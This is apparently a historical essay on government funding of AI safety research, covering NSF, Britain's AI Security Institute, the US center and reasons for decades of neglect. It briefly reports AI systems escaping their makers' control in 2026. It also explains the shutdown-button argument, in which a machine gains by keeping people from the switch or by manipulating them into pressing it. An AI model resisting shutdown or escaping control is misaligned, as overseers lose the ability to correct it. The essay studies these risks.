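Setting aside a fixed share of a research budget is useful for a speculative risk because officials can reserve the money before they know exactly what to study. This approach requires a single large budget and legislators who will agree to it. In 2003, Brad Sherman proposed setting aside 5 percent of the nanotechnology program's budget, but the proposal failed. The same share of DARPA's cognitive computing budget from 2005 to 2008 would have been about $32 million.

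### Governments start to fund AI safety

Congress returned to very capable AI in the *National AI Initiative Act* (2021). The act required federal agencies to plan research on safety, ethics, security, bias and other matters, and an advisory committee to review "progress toward artificial general intelligence", which usually means AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people. Like the 2003 law, the act put the subject on an official list but reserved no money for controlling such machines. The initiative is due to end after ten years.

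I. J. Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine appeared in 1965. As far as the known record shows, governments did not set up programs on the safety of highly capable AI until 2023.

#### The National Science Foundation

In February 2023, the National Science Foundation invited proposals for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. The agency wanted learning systems whose designers specify exactly what "safe" means and then show, by mathematical proof or by analysis backed by tests, that the systems meet that specification. Diana Gordon had worked on the same problem for the Navy 25 years earlier.

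HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists $20 million in planned funding for the program. Some of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder later renamed Coefficient Giving, which recommended a $5 million grant as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

Later that year, NSF announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million. They went to 11 projects, according to ExecutiveGov. GovCIO's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023, With More to Come* reports that the foundation spent more than $800 million on AI in fiscal 2023, so the awards equaled about 1.4 percent of that year's AI spending.

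The foundation said it created the program because AI systems were growing rapidly and being used where mistakes have serious consequences. The private funder's long-standing concern seems a better explanation than public alarm. Public alarm probably had little influence, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than three months before the call for proposals, and a program with outside partners takes time to arrange.

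The program was too large to count as a single grant, so it fits the definition of a safety program, but it did not become permanent. Its last proposal deadline was January 16, 2024, and the foundation has since archived the call.

#### Britain's institute

Britain acted in response to a more public alarm. ChatGPT and its successors had surprised many people with their abilities. In April 2023 the government announced a £100 million task force on advanced AI, and in May leading researchers and company heads signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In November, around the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the task force into the AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in 2025.

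The institute tests powerful AI models, often before companies release them, and researches their risks. It has hired more than 100 technical staff. The American center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the institute's budget.

In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the increase followed security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing.

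The UK AI Security Institute also pays outside researchers to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. In 2025 it launched a £15 million fund that offers grants of up to £1 million, according to its *Alignment Project Application Guidance*. DIGIT reported that Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, called alignment one of the most "under-resourced challenges of our time".

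The fund grew as other sponsors joined, and its first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Only part of that is public money, because the other sponsors include charities and several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as the Canadian and Australian governments.

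The fund's stated aim is AI that will "remain under human control at every step". NASA's lunar factory team had wanted such research to come before wide use, but Britain started the fund when hundreds of millions of people were already using AI. The fund is closed to applications, and the institute says it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

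#### The American center

The Biden administration announced an American AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the same time as the British one. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, and assesses the safety of new AI systems. Leading companies had agreed to share details of their models with the government, but only voluntarily.

The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, under President Trump. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and that the center was then renamed. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Because "superintelligence" here covers every kind of AI, including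 simple chatbots, the name does not show that the center works on machines far more intelligent than people.

The US center for AI safety gets $10 million a year, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. Officials at the center were then asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will let politics affect its findings, while others think it could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money. The White House also planned to move three of the center's senior officials to its own staff, according to a report by The Information, summarized in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

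Members of Congress have tried to give the center a firmer basis:

- Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu of California introduced in April, the center would get $10 million for 2027 and expire after six years. It could not force companies to share information, and no government department could use what they did share to regulate them.
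- A bill by Jay Obernolte, also of California, would provide $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed.

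There is no known record of either bill becoming law by early December 2026.

Reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control led Trump to ask companies in September for "tremendous self-policing". Britain responded to similar news the following month by giving its institute more money. As with asteroids, an alarming event got officials to act but did not determine how much they spent. NASA's planetary defense funding had reached $150 million about a decade after 2010, and even that is 15 times the American center's annual budget.

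### Conditions in each case

The table shows the situation when each program began, along with important later changes. A hazard counts as measurable if people could estimate its likelihood or test for it directly. For AI, testers can measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack or disobeys instructions in a trial, but they cannot reliably calculate the chance that people will lose control of a much more capable model.

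| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1976 | Asteroids, 1998 | Genome ethics, 1990 | AI safety, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable hazard | Not at first; experiments followed within a few years | Yes, from craters and sky surveys | Partly, from past cases of discrimination | Partly; tests cover present models |
| Available technique | Yes: sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria | Yes: telescopes for finding asteroids; NASA tested deflection in 2022 | Yes: ordinary legal and social research | Partly: model testing, but no reliable method of alignment |
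| Named official owner | NIH and its advisory committee | NASA, with one full-time employee as late as 2014 | NIH and the Department of Energy | Britain's institute and the American center; the NSF program has closed |
| Legal mandate | No; NIH used its grant conditions | Requests from Congress; a binding target from 2005 | Not at first; a 5 percent minimum for NIH from 1993 | A general duty to plan safety research in the US; no known law establishing either institute |
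| Alarming event | No accident, but a planned experiment caused concern | Yes: the 1989 near miss and the 1994 impact on Jupiter | No single event | Sudden progress in 2022 and 2023; security incidents in 2026 |

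## Why the attention did not last

NASA held its first workshop on asteroid impacts in 1981 and had a search program 17 years later. Around 1981, its lunar factory team also said that research on controlling advanced machines was imperative, but governments took more than 40 years to set up programs on it. Historians, sociologists and AI researchers have suggested several reasons for the neglect. A good explanation should account for both the times agencies came close to the subject and the times they acted on other speculative dangers.

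### Superhuman machines seemed too distant

Officials planning next year's budget have little reason to spend it on a machine that experts don't expect until the next century. If the long wait was the main obstacle, agencies should have shown the most interest when experts expected the machine soonest.

One reason several officials and advisers gave was that superintelligence was too far in the future. Lighthill refused to look past the year 2000, and the National Research Council's nanotechnology committee called the subject premature. Horvitz and Selman reported that one group on the 2009 panel of AI researchers wanted the public to concentrate on "actionable, shorter-term challenges" instead.

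Experts had also stopped discussing when human-level machines might arrive. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old forecasts for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, got the impression that after about 1973 few experts thought such machines possible in the medium term. He knew of no expert survey on the question between Michie's 1972 poll and 2005. An official who wanted to know whether the machines were getting closer would have had little to read.

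However, the forecasts of the 1960s gave short timelines, and there is no known record of an agency paying for research on control then either. In 1962 Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his estimate for the ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. Even in Michie's poll, 27 percent of respondents expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, a large minority given that many respondents thought this development might end in machines taking over.

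The asteroid program is only a partial counterexample. A large impact is very unlikely in any given year, but one could happen next year, whereas nobody in 1972 could have built a superintelligent machine by 1973. NASA's search shows that an agency will spend money on an unlikely event, but not that it will prepare for an event decades away.

Longer forecasts explain the lack of urgency after 1973 quite well, but they can't explain why shorter ones had produced no safety research in the decade before.

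### The subject was outside the agencies' missions

Mission agencies have to show that their research serves an assigned task. On this view, DARPA and NASA ignored superintelligence because it served neither defense nor spaceflight, and an agency with a broader purpose would have been more willing to fund it.

Sponsors asked what AI was for. According to the National Research Council, Licklider asserted in 1964 that AI was central to ARPA's mission because it was a key to better command and control. Two decades later, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought that "technology base" meant little to outsiders. He expected questions such as "How will it serve the defense mission?", according to historians quoted in Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management*. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), a sociological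 study of the field, concludes that investors wanted industrial benefits or military technology and had no interest in artificial brains.

But the justification did not always restrict the work. For the first 10 to 15 years of ARPA's support, leading AI researchers could regard their work as essentially free of immediate applications. Project MAC at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), calls the founders of AI "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own obsessions. If they could fund chess and theorem proving this way, they could probably have funded a study of control.

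Funding rules tightened around 1969, when Congress passed the Mansfield amendment and ARPA's computing office gave AI its own budget line, which brought closer scrutiny. But NASA, which had its own mission, produced its boldest study 11 years later.

This explanation fits the National Science Foundation less well, because its task was to support science in general. It helped pay for Weld and Etzioni's planning research, but it is not known to have started a program on the safety of highly capable AI before 2023. Money was also available, as federal spending on basic AI research outside the Defense Department rose from $12 million in 1984 to $35 million in 1988, though some of that came from other mission agencies.

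Control was also relevant to the agencies' missions, because a commander needs to be able to stop an autonomous weapon and NASA would have needed a way to switch off a lunar factory. Missions can change too. ARPA had to invent a new one after it lost its role coordinating the Defense Department's research, according to Issues in Science and Technology, and Congress added the asteroid search to NASA's. The mission rules shaped how someone had to present a proposal on control, but did not make one impossible.

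### Failed promises made large claims costly

AI researchers had promised too much, and after their results disappointed, anyone who talked about superhuman machines risked looking foolish. If this is why the attention lapsed, one would expect researchers to have been more cautious in funding proposals than in public, and to have discussed the idea less after each round of failures.

Haigh explains that AI was vulnerable because it depended on a handful of rich sponsors. A few well-connected laboratories did much of the early work. They needed expensive computers and for decades produced little that a company would buy, so they had to persuade those sponsors that spectacular success was close. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically capable of replacing people in every function in organizations. Researchers later suffered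 for such predictions. Muehlhauser quotes the AI scientist Drew McDermott, who wrote in 1976 that the field had always been on the "border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery".

Warning that superhuman machines may escape control can hurt a researcher's credibility as much as promising to build them, because the warning also implies that people can build such machines. A reviewer who has stopped believing that will probably dismiss the danger too. According to *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), AI safety was itself seen as "either science fiction or pseudoscience in its early days".

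This explanation fits the places where people spoke freely. Vinge and Moravec were guests at a symposium and weren't asking NASA for money. Minsky left the subject out of his proposals to ARPA, but in a 1984 afterword to one of Vinge's stories, he warned that a small, careless design error could lead powerful machines to put their own goals ahead of ours.

The timing fits less well, because Minsky and Papert's first silent proposal dates from 1970, before the Lighthill report and most of the disappointment it is supposed to have caused. Haigh also doubts there was a general collapse in the 1970s. Membership of the main American society for AI specialists rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978, while its parent organization, the Association for Computing Machinery, grew by less than half from 1969 to 1978. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a discredited subject, although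 membership measures interest rather than funding, and the elite laboratories may have suffered while the rest of the field grew.

Total federal funding for AI research, including DARPA's Strategic Computing program, recovered in the 1980s, rising from about $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Researchers did not raise long-term control again during those years, which suggests that embarrassment was not the only thing keeping them quiet. The new enthusiasm was for expert systems, and Muehlhauser found that it had little to do with human-level machines.

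British events can also be read differently. Agar found that the Science Research Council had steered Lighthill. Haigh goes further and writes that the council commissioned Lighthill's report to justify ending its support for Michie's laboratory. If Haigh is right, a local quarrel contributed to the best-known attack on AI's promises. The report still affected American funding. According to the National Research Council, it led the Defense Department to set up its own panel on DARPA's AI research, and money moved away from robotics toward work with a direct military purpose.

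Concern for reputation explains well what researchers left out of their proposals. It explains the agencies' behavior less well, because an official could have raised the question without risking a scientific career, as Robert Frosch did for self-replicating machines when he was head of NASA.

### There was no agreed problem to fund

Funders usually support research on questions that a group of specialists considers worth answering. Reviewers can't easily judge a proposal if nobody has agreed what would count as progress, so machine superintelligence may have stayed unfunded because it lacked well-defined projects.

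Some later statements support this. As late as 2020, Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed extinction-level risk from AI at length. They added that computer scientists did not customarily evaluate the possible harms of new technologies in their publications. Selman said in his talk on the intelligence explosion that more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, but that they did not agree on what to do about it.

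AI researchers increasingly judged work by its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing programs. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) argues that this made progress more efficient but tied it to outside interests and discouraged exploration. Researchers could easily rank programs by how many words they recognized, but they had no comparable score for how well people could control a hypothetical superintelligent machine.

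The agencies' own projects are strong evidence against the simple claim that the ideas were too vague to fund. NASA's unpluggability problem, with its list of four abilities, was more precise than many questions that agencies fund. Weld and Etzioni, and later Gordon, worked out parts of the wider problem in detail.

Few people agreed that these problems were parts of one subject. Gordon did take up Weld and Etzioni's challenge. Like NASA's work, both projects were about keeping a capable machine within limits, but neither is known to have started from NASA's question. A researcher who wanted to continue the NASA work would have had no journal or conference devoted to it and few colleagues able to review it.

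Recombinant DNA was an easier case. Selman pointed out that the experiments posed immediate risks to laboratory workers and the public, and that physical containment was a significant step toward dealing with those risks. AI researchers had no comparable containment method that everyone trusted. But the genome project's ethics program shows that an agency can reserve money before the questions are defined and use the grants to help define them.

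### Advocates presented the machines as a benefit or a destiny

The people who talked most about superhuman machines often looked forward to them. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2008), a scholar of religion, compares their books with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He finds three elements in both: a feeling of not belonging in the present world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people so that they can live there in purified bodies. Moravec's robot surgeon, who moves a patient's mind into a computer, fits this pattern closely. In his book of the same title, Geraci (2010) includes Moravec and Kurzweil among the writers who promise that minds copied into machines will live forever.

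Officials told that superintelligence would bring great benefits would want to speed up the work, and those told it was inevitable might see nothing for an agency to do. Either message would discourage a safety program. Inevitability is a poor reason to do nothing, since governments prepare for hurricanes they cannot prevent, but Vinge and Kurzweil had both argued that bans would fail, and neither gave officials much to do about a superhuman machine itself.

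The optimism reached official audiences through Kurzweil's testimony to Congress and the report that Roco and Bainbridge edited. It also appears in a comment published in 2012 with Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*. The comment contrasts the singularity with climate change and says that nobody need "cry in the wilderness for help", because more and more people will join the endeavor "mostly for happy reasons".

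Officials also heard many warnings from NASA's lunar factory team, Vinge, Bill Joy and Sherman. None of these led to a safety program either, so the cheerful tone of the other advocates can't have been the deciding reason there wasn't one.

Enthusiasm does not usually prevent safety research. Supporters of the Human Genome Project expected great benefits, and it funded the largest of the ethics programs that are compared with AI's. The pattern Geraci described may have done more harm by making the subject look religious. An official who saw superintelligence as a substitute for heaven would have treated warnings about it as part of the same faith.

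### Temporary studies left no heirs

Many of the episodes ended because the people involved left. NASA's summer study lasted ten weeks, and Frosch left the agency the following year. Vision-21 was a group of volunteers. The National Research Council's nanotechnology committee ended its work after completing its report, and the AI researchers' panel was also temporary. If nobody is assigned to read the previous report, a later group has to rediscover the question.

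This explanation fits the repetition in the record better than the others. Vinge raised the problem of control again in 1993 without citing the NASA study, and DARPA later worked on all four abilities on the NASA team's list, with no sign that anyone there knew about the list.

Interactive computing, Licklider's favorite idea, fared much better. Haigh recounts that Licklider ran ARPA's computing office, returned to MIT to head the ARPA-funded Project MAC, and then went back to ARPA for a second term. Interactive computing therefore had a determined supporter, as both sponsor and researcher, for more than a decade. No official ever gave research on controlling superhuman machines that kind of sustained support.

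Permanent offices and programs did not always sustain attention, however. The Office of Naval Research outlasted all three of its projects on limiting machines but is not known to have connected them. A permanent nanotechnology program was responsible for Congress's clause on superhuman AI, but no result is known.

People outside government did take up the question. In 1970 Good called for an association to discuss the implications of such machines and safeguards against them, and he hoped for a thorough discussion of both by 1980. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a private organization that first aimed to build safe advanced AI and later turned to the dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Galanos argues that expectations about a technology often move from one social group to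 another instead of fading away. Muehlhauser found that many AI forecasts from the 1990s onward came from a tight-knit group of futurists. The attention had moved to people with fewer ties to the agencies, which may have made officials even less likely to take up the question.

### The case that waiting was reasonable

Perhaps the agencies neglected the subject because there was little useful work to do. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), calls the problem nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and what would help. Someone who starts early may choose the wrong danger or the wrong part of it, or spend years on something that better tools would later make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately was worth less than a tenth as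 much as the same research done later.

The history of AI strongly supports this argument. A safety program founded in 1983 would probably have studied expert systems, because DARPA was funding them, and engineers would have learned to check lists of hand-written rules. The systems that later alarmed governments were neural networks, which learn from enormous amounts of data and have no such list to check. Nobody could have run the important experiments on these networks in 1983, whatever the budget. Selman noted that the approach needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data than researchers had in the 1980s, that many of them had abandoned it, and that they had not predicted its success.

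Yudkowsky worked on little besides machine superintelligence, yet he came to regard most of his work from before 2002 as obsolete, according to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes 20th-century writing on the subject as speculation without the formal framework or observations to support it, and connects the growth of experimental work after 2014 with the new learning systems. Researchers also can't find out which of their precautions work if a danger lies entirely in the future, a difficulty that *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector* describes as continuing.

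An early program could also have done damage by tying the subject to a passing technique, or by producing a confident report that discouraged later work, as the ALPAC report apparently did for machine translation. Ord warned that a movement that grows too quickly can change its values or collapse.

#### What could have come earlier

Ord still thought it was worth more to start early on some work, namely checking whether people were heading in the right direction, training them, and bringing in more. He also thought research that has to proceed in a fixed sequence needs an early start, because adding staff at the end can't make up for missing steps, but he was least sure of this point. He thought early work on growth or direction might produce ten times as much value, and some early technical research might be necessary to learn whether a risk was credible.

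Theory is the clearest example, because some of it needs no advanced machine. Burden and colleagues describe a result by Nate Soares and others about an AI system with a shutdown button. Suppose a machine always chooses the plan with the highest expected score, and its ordinary plan is worth 10 points. Its designers must decide how many points a shutdown is worth:

- If it is worth less than 10, the machine gains by keeping people away from the button.
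- If it is worth more than 10, the machine gains by making people press it.
- If it is worth exactly 10, the machine gains by gambling. Take a risky plan with an even chance of 20 points or nothing, which is worth 10 on average. If the machine can get itself shut down after a bad result, it collects 10 points instead of nothing, so the plan is now worth (20 + 10) ÷ 2, or 15.

The argument supplies the motive missing from the NASA team's list of abilities. It requires only expected utility theory, which economists had formalized in the 1940s, so a mathematician with a small grant could have worked it out within a few years of the 1980 study.

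The result might still have been of limited use. Burden and colleagues point out that people don't choose their actions by maximizing a score, and that advanced AI might not either. But the result would have shown that, for a wide range of designs, a switch alone does not solve the problem.

Forecasting would have been cheaper still, and RAND had already developed a suitable method. Officials could have repeated Michie's poll every five years to see whether expectations were changing, and asked respondents for their reasons to learn what to watch for.

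The argument from training depends on the field growing. If five people had begun work on control in 1980 and their number had risen by 10 percent a year, there would have been about 300 of them by 2023. Five people who began in 2014 would have become about 12 at the same rate. The rate is an assumption, and a field without jobs might have died out instead. But governments that set up AI safety programs in 2023 needed experienced people at once, and more funding could not give new recruits 20 years of experience in a few months.

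The agencies were probably right not to start a large technical program before about 2010. They had much less reason to do nothing, since a recurring poll, a few fellowships and one follow-up study would have cost less than one year of almost any program in DARPA's cognitive computing budget. Most agencies were also not deliberately waiting. An agency that decides to wait usually says what development would make it look again, and there is no known record of any agency doing so.

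### What is missing from the archive

All of these tests rely on surviving documents that people can find. Published reports are in libraries and online, but rejected proposals usually stay in an agency's files or a researcher's drawer, and classified work may remain secret for decades. The record is therefore much more complete for published reports than for rejected proposals.

Much of the standard history of AI relies on a narrow range of sources. The National Research Council based its chapter on AI largely on published accounts and interviews, and acknowledged that it drew little from the records of funding agencies and researchers. Haigh notes that historians have concentrated on a few elite laboratories, whose members also wrote most of the memoirs. According to Agar, professional historians of science have written surprisingly few general histories of AI.

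Agar's work shows how much private papers can change the historical account. He used Lighthill's papers at University College London and Michie's at the British Library. Michie's include the first 35 pages of a submission that Brian Flowers, the chairman, made to the Science Research Council. Someone identified only as "J" had passed the pages to Michie. Readers of the published report could not have known about such exchanges.

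The gap in the written record is probably widest for the 1960s. ARPA supported favored groups without formal competitive review, and MIT's AI project had begun in 1957 with a spoken agreement for a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. Sponsors wrote the least down in the years when they were most tolerant of ambitious ideas, so Minsky and Licklider could have discussed the control of superhuman machines many times without any record of it.

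Documents missing from the known record could also favor one explanation over another. Von Tiesenhausen's proposal for a further NASA study of replicating systems and Rosen's attempt to interest the National Science Foundation are known mainly because a later book on self-replicating machines mentions them. If the agencies' files contain similar proposals on control, with reviewers' comments that the work was too distant or outside the mission, then officials turned down research that people were ready to do. If the files contain none, the explanation lies more with researchers, who did not propose the work.
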